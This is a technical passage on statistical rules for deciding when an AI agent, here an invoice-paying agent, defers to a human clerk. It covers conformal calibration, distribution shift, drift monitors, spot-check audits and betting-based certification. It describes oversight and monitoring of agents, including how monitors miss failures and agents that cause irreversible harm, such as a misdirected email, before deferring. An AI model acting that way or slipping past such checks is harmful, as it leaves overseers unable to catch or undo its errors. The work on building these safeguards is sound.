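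| Test | Final answer only | Request or search only | Whole run | Whole run with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated chain of tools | 10.4% | – | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Search among SQuAD passages | 31.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scripted SQuAD agent | 12.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Live SQuAD agent with a counting tool | 35.5% | 14.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% |

The scripted agent provides the clearest evidence for calibrating on whole runs. With that agent, the whole-run rule intervened slightly less often than the final-answer rule (55.0% against 58.8%) and let through far fewer failures. In the SQuAD search test, though, looking only at the search did almost as well as looking at the whole run.

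In the live test, the plain whole-run rule let through nearly three times as many failures as the target allowed. The theorem doesn't apply here because the harder tasks were not exchangeable with the calibration tasks. The corrected version met the target, but it intervened on 86.4% of tasks.

Most of those interventions were justified, since the search alone failed in 91.4% of the tasks. The published rates imply that the corrected rule and the final-answer rule each accepted good runs in about 8.1% of tasks. The corrected rule therefore stopped many more failures without stopping more good runs overall. But it accepted runs in 13.6% of tasks, including failed runs in 5.5% of tasks, so about 40% of the runs it accepted had failed. The 8% target doesn't limit that share, because it applies to accepted failures as a share of all tasks (the executed-harm rate), not as a share of accepted runs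 (the selective risk).

All the tests used scripted agents rather than large language models. The agents' tools were simple, and each run had only a few places where it could fail. The experiments support looking at the whole run, but they don't test the method on a 50-step task.

### Long runs and short ones

The combined score rises with the number of steps, even if no single step looks worrying. Three steps that each score 0.05 give a run score of 0.14, and 50 such steps give 0.92. A threshold calibrated mostly on short runs would send nearly all long ones to the clerk. Opoku and Banahene also offer a weighted average of the step scores, which doesn't grow with length. But with equal weights, 49 steps at 0.02 and one at 0.90 average less than 0.04, so a run with one terrible step can still get a low score.

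KnowNo's worst-step score avoids both problems, although a longer task still has more chances to contain a bad step.

Failures can also be concentrated in long tasks, as in any other group. The company can set a separate threshold for long tasks, but it has to identify them from information available at the start, such as the number of lines on the account. The final number of steps isn't known until the run ends, and it partly reflects how the run went. When Lin and colleagues had an agent answer questions by looking up articles, it succeeded in 77% of runs that took three steps and 13% of those that reached the limit of six.

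The error in a model's estimate of its chance of success also changes during a run. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates of its chance of completing the task were on average about 12 percentage points too low in the first ten steps and 42 points too high in the last ten of the 50 steps. The late estimates matter most for a rule that must stop runs that are failing, and a single correction for all steps would leave much of this error.

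The number of steps taken so far predicted failure better than the model's own estimate did. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, the step count scored 0.76 and the model's estimate 0.53. For Llama-3.1-8B, the model's estimate scored 0.29, so the runs in which it was more confident were more likely to fail. But for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the shorter question-answering task, the step count was no better than chance, while the model's estimate ranked runs usefully. A company should therefore try the step count as a score, or as part of one, before relying on the agent's stated confidence.

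### Too few checked runs

Whole-run calibration needs fewer cases, but each case takes more work to check. Ren and colleagues needed about four hours to label 400 examples for their multi-step task. An auditor who spends an hour on each 50-step reconciliation would need 99 hours to check the minimum number of cases for a 1% budget, and would have to repeat this for every group of tasks with its own threshold. A guarantee with 95% confidence would take at least 299 hours.

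Late steps are especially hard to study because few runs reach them. In the question-answering test, only 15 of 300 runs reached the sixth step. Lin and colleagues point out that the number of runs without an earlier error also shrinks with every step, so an estimate of the error rate at step 40 may be based on very little data.

Replacing the model makes this worse. The company can reuse its checked invoices for single decisions, but a new model working through a 50-step task takes different steps, which the old labels don't cover. Someone has to audit the new runs unless a program can check the final result. Software tests sometimes make that possible, but for a supplier's account there is often no known correct result to compare against.

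### Harm before the agent defers

ToolChain-CRC counts a run as harmless whenever the system intervenes. That makes sense if the agent only prepares an answer that nobody has used yet. But an agent might email confidential prices to the wrong supplier at step 6 and defer at step 15. The clerk could then stop the payment but couldn't recall the email, and the formula would still record no loss.

The company can fix this by counting any harm that happens before the agent defers. The combined run score never falls as the agent adds steps, so the program can update it before each action and defer as soon as the score passes the threshold. Raising the threshold can only delay or prevent deferral, so the harm can only stay the same or increase. Conformal risk control requires this condition, so the same formula gives the threshold.

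Early deferral matters because agents can make serious mistakes early and with high confidence. In the ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first one came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models gave their action at that step about 85% confidence. The agents got back to where they had been before the error in roughly 60% of these runs, but only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error and 8% of Llama's succeeded.

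Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agents used up undoing the damage. Difficult tasks may explain part of it, since they cause both more errors and more failures. Either way, a rule that waits for clear signs of trouble may leave the human too little time to save the task.

A single risk score also doesn't reflect whether a mistake can be undone. Opening the wrong file and emailing the wrong person may be equally likely errors, but asking first matters much more before the email. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend judging an intervention by how much it would improve the result compared with letting the agent continue. A simple version for an invoice agent would require approval before any message or payment leaves the company, and use the calibrated threshold for steps the agent can undo.

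### Runs that the rule changes

If deferring ends the agent's part in a task, the company can calibrate on records of agents that worked alone. For any threshold, it can see from these records where the agent would have stopped and what it had done by then. The clerk takes over from there, so the company doesn't need to know how the agent would have continued.

Often, though, the agent asks a question and then resumes work. The old records don't contain the clerk's answer or the steps that would have followed it. Changing the threshold changes when the agent asks, and so produces different runs. KnowNo avoids the problem by assuming that the human always returns the robot to the labelled path. ToolChain-CRC treats a repeated search as an intervention that removes the loss, although the new search could also fail.

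The same difficulty arises in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that combines a cheap language model with an expensive one. In each round, the cheap model answers a question and the expensive one checks the answer. A controller then accepts one of their answers or asks for another round, up to four in total. A conformal threshold determines which of these choices are available to the controller, so a controller using the threshold encounters different situations than the controller that produced the training data did.

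During training, Si and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to recorded choices that the thresholded controller would make less often. They then freeze the controller and recalibrate its threshold on questions not used in training. The system can follow every choice that remains open because four rounds produce at most eight answers. An agent with 50 steps can't try every branch this way, especially when some branches send money.

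A company can use old runs to choose a threshold, freeze the whole system, and test it on fresh tasks with the clerk taking part. If 59 randomly chosen tasks all succeed, the binomial formula gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%. The calculation doesn't require independent steps or a perfect clerk, because it uses only whether each task succeeded. But the tasks must be independent of one another, and the company has to start the count again if it changes the model, clerk or threshold.

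## What happens when conditions differ from the calibration data?

A test on 59 fresh tasks describes the agent, the suppliers and the clerk only as they were during the test. A threshold has the same weakness, because it suits the invoices that the auditor checked in spring, and the agent may still be using it in autumn, when several things have changed.

### Five kinds of change

Suppose foreign invoices rise from 10% of the company's total to 50% after the foreign branch opens, but the right answer for any given invoice stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, a change in the inputs but not in how they relate to the answers.

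In label shift, harmful cases become more or less common but look the same as before. Suppose the share of bad invoices rises from 4% to 8%. A threshold that stopped 80% of bad invoices still stops 80%, so the missed-deferral rate stays at 20%, but the executed-harm rate doubles from 0.8% to 1.6%.

A tool or interface may change. For example, the supplier database may now return an empty record when it finds no match, where it used to return an error. If those errors raised the risk score, the score will now be low for some of the most suspicious invoices. This is a concept shift, in which the same input or score no longer means the same thing. A new tax rule has a similar effect if it changes the right answer for a familiar invoice.

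The company may also update the model, and a more confident one will score the same invoices differently.

The agent's own actions can change the cases too. If the agent also orders supplies and starts to favour the cheapest sellers, next month's invoices will come from sellers the auditor has never seen.

### Weighting old cases by their resemblance to new ones

For covariate shift, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, keep the old calibration cases but count some of them more than others. The weight w of a case is how common such cases are now, divided by how common they were during calibration. In the example, a foreign invoice has a weight of 50/10 = 5 and a domestic one 50/90 = 0.56. When a new invoice x arrives, calibration invoice i receives the share

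pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)].

The new invoice gets the remaining share, and the method treats its score as infinite. The threshold is the smallest score for which the calibration invoices scoring at or below it have shares totaling at least 1 − α. With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

Unequal weights make the calibration set less informative, because a few cases largely determine the threshold. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

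(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If 100 of the 1,000 calibration invoices are foreign, the effective sample size is about 360. If only 10 are foreign, each has a weight of 50 and the effective sample size is about 40. A new foreign invoice then carries 50/1,050 of the total weight, or about 4.8%, which is the weighted form of the 1/(n + 1) floor. With any error budget below that, the threshold for foreign invoices is infinite and the agent defers on all of them.

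Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. When they made some conditions more common in the test data than in the calibration data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell from 90.2% to 82.2%, against a target of 90%. Using the correct weights raised it to 90.8%. Coverage then varied more from trial to trial than it had without the shift, about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size.

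In practice, the company has to estimate the weights, which it can do by training a classifier to tell old invoices from new ones. If the classifier gives an invoice a probability p of being new, the weight is p/(1 − p). This takes many new invoices, but nobody has to work out the correct answers for them. On the wing data, estimated weights gave 91.0% coverage.

Each wing measurement had only five input numbers, though. An invoice with its email thread contains far more information, which makes the weights hard to estimate. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the problem is easier if the change comes from one simple feature. If invoices within each branch look the same as before, the company only needs to compare each branch's old and new share of the total, as in the example.

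The guarantee depends on two assumptions. First, the right answer for a given invoice must not have changed since calibration, so weights don't help when a new tax rule changes it. Second, every kind of invoice that arrives now must have had some chance of appearing during calibration, a condition that newer work such as *KMM-CP* (2026) also states. If foreign invoices had no chance of appearing, the calibration set contains none to weight.

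A company that already has separate thresholds for domestic and foreign invoices doesn't need weights for this change. The guarantee for each group still holds when the mix of invoices changes, as long as the invoices within that group are still exchangeable.

For label shift, the weight depends on the right answer instead of the input. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit this version to a 2021 paper by Podkopaev and Ramdas. The same idea applies to the conformal risk control rule with 999 checked invoices and a 1% budget, which let 9 harmful calibration invoices through. If harmful invoices are now twice as common, each one counts double, and so does the reserve for the new case. Only 4 may then pass, since 2 × 4 + 2 reaches the limit of 10. But the company has to know that the rate has doubled, which usually means checking new invoices.

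### Trusting recent cases more

Those weights correct for one known kind of change. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, instead ask how much coverage any change could cost. The user fixes a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, for example giving less weight to older invoices. They prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (w̃₁d₁ + … + w̃ₙdₙ), where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

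Here dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole list of scores would change if calibration case i and the new case swapped places. The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions that case i and the new case came from. The bound depends only on scores, so a change that doesn't affect them, such as a supplier's new letterhead, doesn't weaken it.

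Suppose the distribution drifts by at most ε = 0.0001 per invoice, and the company multiplies the weight by ρ = 0.99 for each step back in time. The lost coverage is then at most 2ε/(1 − ρ) = 0.0002/0.01 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points, so a 90% target still ensures at least 88% coverage.

Giving old cases less weight also raises the smallest error budget the agent can use. With a decay of 0.99, the weights add up to only about 100, however long the record, so the budget can't go below 1%. A decay of 0.999 lowers this minimum to 0.1% but raises the possible loss of coverage to 20 percentage points. A small error budget therefore requires slow decay, which makes this bound nearly useless under steady drift.

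After a sudden change, the loss of coverage is at most ρᵏ, where ρ is the decay and k is the number of cases checked since the change. With a decay of 0.99, the limit is 37 percentage points after 100 checked invoices, 5 after 300 and 1 after 459.

The company can't calculate these losses from its data alone because it doesn't know the distances. The drift of 0.0001 was an assumption about suppliers. Barber and colleagues leave open whether any method could determine from the data that coverage is likely to hold. They note that if a new case comes from a distribution unlike anything before, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions. The loss adds to the allowed error rate, so a loss of 2 points is tolerable when that rate is 10% but could triple the error rate when it is 1%.

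Still, weighting recent cases more heavily worked well on Australian electricity records from 1996 to 1999. With a 90% target, it covered the true value 89.0% of the time, compared with 85.2% for ordinary conformal prediction. The ordinary method reached 89.9% when the records were shuffled to make them exchangeable, so changes over time explain its shortfall. Also giving recent cases more weight in the prediction model produced 89.3% coverage, with narrower intervals than the ordinary method's. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the same bound to risk control, which is closer to what a payment agent needs.

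### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

Another approach makes no assumption about how the cases change and corrects the rule after each result. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α used to compute the threshold with a working value αₜ, which they update after every round:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

The error errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the working value from 10% to 9.1%, which makes the next set larger, while a hit raises it from 10% to 10.1%. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the working value settles where about one round in ten is a miss.

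The long-run guarantee follows from a short argument. If αₜ falls below 0, the set contains every answer and can't miss, so αₜ rises again. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty and must miss, so αₜ falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Over T rounds, the total change in αₜ is γ times the difference between αT and the number of misses, and that change is limited. This gives

|average error − α| ≤ [max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ] / (Tγ),

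where α₁ is the starting value. If it starts at the 10% target with a step size of 0.01, the number of misses is always within 91 of the expected number. The average error is therefore within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 rounds and within 0.91 after 10,000.

After 1,000 invoices, the guarantee thus allows up to 191 misses, and they could all come in the weeks after the foreign branch opens. For a 1% target, it allows 110 misses in the first 1,000 invoices and 200 in the first 10,000, twice the target rate. A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the agent erratic. With a step of 0.1, two misses in a row take the working value from 10% to below zero, and the agent defers on every invoice until the value rises back above zero.

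A useless rule can also meet a coverage target that is averaged over time. A program that puts every possible answer into nine sets out of ten and leaves the tenth empty has exactly 90% coverage. The adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès behaved much better than that in tests on stock prices. They measured coverage over 500-day windows and showed results for four stocks on which the fixed method had clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage strayed from 90% no more than chance would explain.

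The 2021 paper also has a result about errors at individual times, which assumes, among other things, that the size of the shift is known. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a similar short-term bound without three of those assumptions, on the grounds that none of them can be expected to hold in practice.

The method can also respond to updated models. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty for Continuous Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu) used it to forecast quality scores for 50 AI agents from signals collected every hour. The forecast intervals widened by 35% after new releases and then settled again.

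That use provides the true outcome of every round, which the update rule needs. An invoice agent often lacks this information. When the agent pays an invoice without asking a human, months may pass before anyone checks the payment, and until then the program has no basis for raising or lowering the working value.

### When the agent's own choices change the cases

An agent that chooses its own suppliers changes the cases again after every round of learning. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, start from a general result. Put the new case and the n calibration cases into a bag and forget their order. The weight of each case is the probability that it was the last to arrive:

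weight of case i = probability of all orderings with case i last / probability of all orderings.

Under exchangeability, every weight is 1/(n + 1). With the correct weights, coverage is at least 1 − α for any distribution that has a probability density. But 100 cases have about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings, and the formula for the weights requires the probability of each one.

When the agent causes the shift, some of these probabilities are available. For example, the program that chooses a supplier can record the probability of each choice. The probability of how that supplier's invoices turn out is unknown, but it cancels out of the formula if it stays the same over time. Prinster and colleagues then approximate the weights using only the most recent steps. With 100 cases, looking back two steps requires about 10,000 terms.

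One experiment tested conformal prediction on a program that repeatedly chose which fluorescent protein to measure next. With a neural network as the predictor, ordinary conformal prediction and an earlier one-step correction both lost coverage. Corrections that looked back three or four steps kept coverage on target for all ten rounds, but some of the intervals were infinite, which for an agent means deferring. Limiting how far the program's choices could shift kept the intervals finite but left the program less freedom to explore. The paper describes this as a tension between control, which changes conditions, and statistics, which requires consistency.

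Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, turn that restriction into the thing they calibrate. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The company has an old policy that it knows to be safe enough and a new one that may perform better. The method mixes them:

probability of an action ∝ min(new probability, β × old probability).

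Suppose that for a certain kind of invoice, the old agent paid alone 10% of the time and deferred 90% of the time, while the new agent would pay alone 80% of the time and defer 20%. With β = 1, the smaller of the two agents' probabilities is 0.1 for paying and 0.2 for deferring. After rescaling these to add up to 1, the mixed agent pays alone a third of the time. It behaves like the old agent when β is small enough and like the new agent when β is large.

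To choose β, the method reweights the old agent's results to estimate the harm from each mixture. It starts with the most cautious mixture and moves towards bolder ones until the estimate, including a reserve for the new case, exceeds the budget. The expected loss is then at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration case is replaced by another. With a 5% budget, a maximum loss of 1 and an ε of 1%, the limit is 5.95%.

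In a test on designing artificial sequences, more than 80% of the uncontrolled model's proposals soon broke the design rules. The method kept the rate near the chosen budget while the designs improved. Some controlled versions slightly outperformed the uncontrolled one, but only with budgets above 60%, which is far too loose for payments. The guarantee also requires exact weights, which the experiments approximated, and it assumes that situations don't change for other reasons. If the old agent never paid a certain kind of invoice alone, its records contain no data on what happens when an agent does.

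### Widening the margin before a change of policy

These methods let the agent's choices change but assume that the world responds to each choice as before. However, suppliers who notice that the agent has become less strict may send a different kind of invoice. Recalibrating after they do so is too late for the invoices already paid, and records from before the change show how suppliers treated a stricter agent.

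Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, study this problem for a self-driving car near a pedestrian. The car predicts the pedestrian's path and keeps clear of a zone of radius r around it. If the car drives closer, the pedestrian reacts, and the old radius may be too small. Before each change of plan, the method therefore sets

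new radius ≥ q + K × (largest change in the car's controls).

The first term, q, comes from calibration on runs under the current plan. With 1,000 runs, a 90% safety target and 95% confidence, q is the 939th smallest of the observed prediction errors. K limits how far the pedestrian's path can move for each unit of change in the controls. If K is correct, then with 95% confidence the pedestrian stays within the new radius in at least 90% of runs under the next plan. The car is also safe in at least 90% of runs if it can find a plan that avoids the whole zone.

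The new plan depends on the new radius, which in turn depends on the new plan. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues resolve this with a single number, κ, which limits how much each metre of change in the radius can move the pedestrian's path. When q is no larger than the current radius r, the rule is

new radius = (q + κr) / (1 + κ).

If the current radius is 2 metres, calibration on the car's own data gives 1 metre, and κ is 0.5, the car must use a new radius of 1.33 metres rather than go straight to 1 metre. If the calibrated radius q is larger than the current radius r, a similar formula widens the radius, provided κ is below 1.

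In simulation, the radius shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78. Coverage of the pedestrian's path and the car's safety rate both stayed at the 90% target. When a version recalibrated every time but left out the extra margin, the pedestrian left the zone in almost every early run. Two versions that kept their first calibration also failed in almost every run.

A second simulation, with one drone flying among five others, is weaker evidence for safety. The radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1, but there were no collisions under any of the rules compared. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions, so they reacted little to changes in the first drone's policy. The simulation also used κ = 0.6, while the proof that the radius settles requires κ below one third, though the safety guarantee for each step does not.

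*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar offset for other controllers. These methods all depend on a limit to how strongly the surroundings react. Engineers can sometimes derive that limit for vehicles, but nobody has a comparable one for suppliers or fraudsters. A company can still follow the procedure by loosening the threshold in small steps, keeping a margin at each step, and recalibrating before the next.

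### Alarms for a broken assumption

A monitor can test exchangeability while the agent works. For each new case whose outcome is known, it computes a p-value, which here is the share of scores in the pool higher than the new one, with ties broken at random. If the cases are exchangeable, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A run of small p-values means the new scores are unusually high.

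The monitor turns these p-values into an anytime-valid alarm that works like ToolChain-CRC's. It keeps a running number that starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor after each case. In the simplest version, the factor is 1.5 − p, which averages 1 if the cases are exchangeable. If the alarm goes off when the number reaches 100, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1%. If every new p-value were 0.1, the number would grow by 40% each time and pass 100 after 14 cases.

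A plain monitor of this kind also reacts to harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with two alarms. One tracks only the inputs. When it detects a change, the main monitor starts to reweight the calibration cases, as in weighted conformal prediction, and raises its own alarm only if the reweighted scores still look wrong. The pattern of alarms can help a company identify the likely cause and choose a response.

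| Change in inputs | Main alarm | Likely cause | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A mild change in the mix of cases | Use the weighted threshold |
| Yes | Yes | Inputs too unlike the calibration cases | Defer on the new kind of case and recalibrate |
| No | Yes | Different right answers for familiar inputs | Defer on all cases the change could affect |

Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless change in the mix of patients in medical spending records. The plain monitor raised an alarm even though coverage had not fallen, while WATCH raised none. WATCH needed an average of 116 to 190 cases to detect harmful changes in the right answers on three data sets, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracked coverage errors directly.

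Those delays are calculated as if every outcome becomes known. If the company receives 1,000 invoices a month and audits a random 5% of them, collecting 116 to 190 checked cases takes two to four months. The input alarm can be faster because it works without the right answers, but it can't detect a new tax rule that leaves the invoices looking the same.

As with ToolChain-CRC's alarm, the guarantee limits only false alarms. It also assumes that each new case may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. Early versions of the paper left out this assumption. The researchers corrected their original theorem after finding a counterexample, and they report that the experiments are unaffected.

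### Recalibrating or withdrawing autonomy

The company doesn't need an alarm for changes it makes itself. It should recalibrate before it installs a new model or connects a new database.

After an unexpected alarm, the company's response depends on whether the old cases are still informative. If only the mix of invoices has changed, the company can reweight the old cases and let the agent continue, as long as the effective sample size is large enough for the error budget. If the right answers have changed, or the calibration set has nothing like a new kind of invoice, the agent should defer on the affected invoices until someone has checked enough of them. With a separate threshold for each group, the agent can keep paying domestic invoices while the clerk handles the foreign ones.

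If the change affects everything, the clerk reviews all 1,000 invoices a month instead of the usual 200. At that rate, it takes about nine days to check 299 invoices, the minimum needed for a 1% budget with 95% confidence. In the meantime, fixed limits such as the ban on paying more than $10,000 without approval still work because they don't depend on exchangeability.

Full deferral has one statistical advantage because the clerk sees every kind of invoice, including those the agent would have paid alone. Once the agent resumes work, the clerk again sees mainly the high-scoring ones. Unless the company also audits some of the payments the agent makes alone, the monitor and the adaptive update lose the outcomes of those payments, which are the most important ones for both.

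## Can the rule be corrected in use, when only deferred cases are checked?

The clerk's reviews alone can't show whether the threshold needs correcting. In the monthly example, the clerk finds 32 bad invoices among the deferred ones, and the agent pays another 8 that nobody notices. The records would look the same if the agent had paid 80 bad invoices or none.

No calculation on such records can make up for the missing outcomes. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves this by comparing two worlds with identical records. In one, all the recent payments with unknown outcomes are fine, and in the other they are all bad. Any rule based on these records behaves the same way in both worlds, so if it ever lets the agent act alone, its guarantee fails in the second.

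Checking payments at random helps because the company can then use the checked payments to learn about the rest. The answers may still come late. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the system learns the right answer to a deferred case only after the case has waited in the experts' queue.

### Asking where help matters most

Kiyani and colleagues limit the missed-deferral rate by having the agent ask when the probability that asking would improve the result is above a threshold. They prove that this rule is the best one because each request contributes its probability toward the target, so asking where the probability is highest reaches the target with the fewest requests.

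Suppose 100 of 1,000 invoices are doubtful, and each has a 30% chance that the clerk would turn a wrong payment into a right one. The other 900 are routine, and the chance for each is 1%. Asking would help on about 39 invoices, 30 doubtful and 9 routine. If the agent asks only about the doubtful ones, it misses 9 of the 39, or 23%. To reduce the share it misses to 10%, it must also ask about 510 routine invoices.

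The agent doesn't know these probabilities, so it uses a score as a stand-in and adjusts the threshold as it goes.

### Spot checks and weighted corrections

When the score reaches the threshold, the agent always asks. Otherwise it still asks with a small probability μ, which makes that request a spot check. If it asks and the help made a difference, the threshold changes:

new threshold = old threshold − (η/p) × (m − α).

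Here η is the step size, α is the target and p is the agent's probability of asking. The value of m is 0 if the score reached the threshold and 1 − μ if the request was a spot check. The threshold doesn't change if the agent didn't ask or the help made no difference.

With μ = 5%, a 10% target and a step size of 0.01, the threshold rises by 0.001 after an ordinary request that helped and falls by 0.17 after a spot check that helped. The fall is larger because the formula divides by 5%, so that each miss found by a spot check stands for about 20 cases, 19 of which nobody checked. The rises and falls balance when the agent misses exactly 10% of the cases where asking would have helped.

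A jump of 0.17 is large for a score that runs from 0 to 1, and one lucky or unlucky spot check can cause it. Kiyani and colleagues tried values of μ from 5% to 70% on one task. Higher values gave a steadier error rate that reached the target sooner, but they also made the agent ask for help more often.

The program can also adjust the score after each request to better predict whether help will matter, again giving spot checks more weight. The guarantee doesn't depend on these adjustments, which only reduce the number of requests.

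### What the limit costs

The guarantee makes no assumption about the cases, the agent or the helper. For any number of rounds fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random spot checks,

missed-deferral rate ≤ α + (1 + 2η/μ)/(ηN) + √(8 log(4/δ)/(μN)) + 4 log(4/δ)/(3μN),

where N is the number of cases so far in which asking would have helped. The first addition comes from the same kind of argument as for adaptive conformal inference, since the threshold can't wander far outside the range from 0 to 1. The other two allow for luck in the spot checks, and the square root is the main one.

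The table gives the additions for μ = 5%, 95% confidence and a step size of 0.01. The last column is based on the invoice company's 40 such cases a month.

| Cases where asking would have helped | Main term | All three terms | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84 points | 109 points | 25 months |
| 10,000 | 26 points | 29 points | 21 years |
| 100,000 | 8 points | 9 points | 208 years |

After two years, the theorem's bound on this company's error rate is 119%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. A firm with 100 times as many invoices would reach the last row in about two years, and with a 10% target it could then be confident that its error rate was below 19%. Raising μ to 20% halves the main term, but the clerk would have to spot-check about 160 of the 800 invoices that the agent would otherwise pay alone.

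The formula is looser than it has to be because the proof combines two sources of random variation into one term. Treating them separately would cut the 84 points to about 51. But much of the uncertainty comes from how few misses the spot checks find. If the agent misses 10% of 1,000 such cases, spot checks at 5% find only about five of the 100 misses, and finding five is consistent with a total of anywhere from roughly 30 to 230.

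*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same update and gets a much tighter bound, but for a weaker guarantee. It counts every error the AI system makes and assumes that the auditor corrects every error it checks. The share of errors that escape then differs from the target by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where η is the step size, γ is the spot-check rate and n is the expected number of errors. With a step size of 0.01 and 5% spot checks, that is 12 percentage points after 1,000 expected errors. The bound applies to the ratio of expected escaped errors to expected errors, so a single company's run can exceed it.

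The limit works in both directions, so it also stops the rule from being far more cautious than the user asked. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that it is still weak when errors are rare. They also give a more complicated method that, in the long run, audits as rarely as any method can while keeping the error limit. Even that method can't always match the best rule chosen in hindsight, because it has to allow for errors that haven't happened yet, while the hindsight rule only has to meet the limit on average over the whole period.

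### How well models choose for themselves

Kiyani and colleagues tested their method on diagnosing patients, answering questions about tables, planning household chores and solving competition maths problems. Depending on the task, help meant further test results, a database query, details about the home or hints from a stronger language model that stood in for a human expert. The agents were Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old or small models.

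They first let each model decide when to ask. The table shows the share of useful requests that the model failed to make, followed by the share it would have missed if it had asked just as often but at random.

| Task | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 71% / 77% | 53% / 53% | 28% / 46% |
| Table questions | 11% / 24% | 43% / 54% | 63% / 70% |
| Household plans | 58% / 58% | 34% / 37% | 46% / 51% |
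| Maths | 71% / 72% | 14% / 35% | 37% / 47% |

In three of the twelve cells, the model was no more than half a percentage point better than chance. Gemini was far better than chance at maths, but it asked for help on 65% of the problems, and help mattered on only 4% of them.

The researchers then set their method's target to each model's own missed-deferral rate and compared how often the method and the model asked a human. With a score learned from the text of the request, the method asked less often than the model in all twelve cells. With a learned correction to the model's stated confidence, it asked less often in eleven. Stated confidence alone was unreliable and sometimes led the method to ask more often than the model.

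This is good evidence that the learned score finds the useful requests better than the models do. It is weaker evidence of safety, because the target miss rates ranged from 11% to 71%. A company that wants to miss 2% of the useful requests would learn almost nothing from this experiment. The spot-check rates, between 5% and 40%, were also often higher than a busy clerk could handle.

The missed-deferral rate also doesn't count cases where asking for help makes the answer worse. On the diagnosis task, help corrected Qwen's wrong answers for 10.6% of patients, but its overall accuracy fell from 37.4% alone to 36.9% with help. Help must therefore have turned right answers into wrong ones for about 11% of patients. If Qwen asked about every patient, it would miss no useful request, but it would be slightly less accurate than if it never asked.

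### Betting against an unsafe threshold

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, instead limit the selective risk and want the limit to hold at every moment. Their example is a hospital that runs its own medical assistant, retrains it every week, and has agreed that at most 5% of the answers it releases may fail an automatic check of doses and guidelines. An early cluster of failures would break that agreement even if the average over the year were at most 5%.

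Ordinary confidence limits are valid only for a number of cases chosen beforehand, so they don't suit a rule that is corrected in use. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes how, in practice, a team watches a reliability figure and ships the agent when the figure looks good. If the team looks often enough, even an unreliable agent will eventually show a good figure by chance.

The solution is to treat the test as a series of bets. For each candidate threshold, take the claim that it is unsafe, meaning that the outputs it would release fail at a rate of at least α. The program starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim. Each time an output scores at or below the threshold, it multiplies the stake by

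- 1 + bα if the output passes the check
- 1 − b(1 − α) if it fails

where b is the size of the bet. If the failure rate is exactly α, the factor averages 1. If it is higher, the average is below 1, so nobody can expect to profit from betting against a true claim. A running stake of this kind is an e-process.

This is useful because of Ville's inequality, which *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) describes as a sequential extension of Markov's inequality. Markov's inequality implies that if a quantity is never negative and averages at most 1, its chance of being 150 or more at a given time is at most 1 in 150. Ville's inequality puts the same limit on the chance of ever reaching 150. If the chance were greater, a gambler could stop at 150 and come out ahead on average, which is impossible with these bets. The alarms in the last two sections rely on the same fact.

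Khosravi and Huo run one such test for each of 15 thresholds. To keep the total chance of a false certificate at 10%, they require each stake to reach 150 before its threshold passes. The agent uses the loosest threshold that has passed, and defers on everything until one does.

Larger bets speed up certification but lose more on each failure. With a 5% budget and the largest bet allowed, a correct output adds 2.6% to the stake and a failure halves it, so certification takes 193 correct outputs in a row. Betting the whole stake would reduce this to 98, the same number as the binomial formula gives, but a single failure would wipe out the stake permanently.

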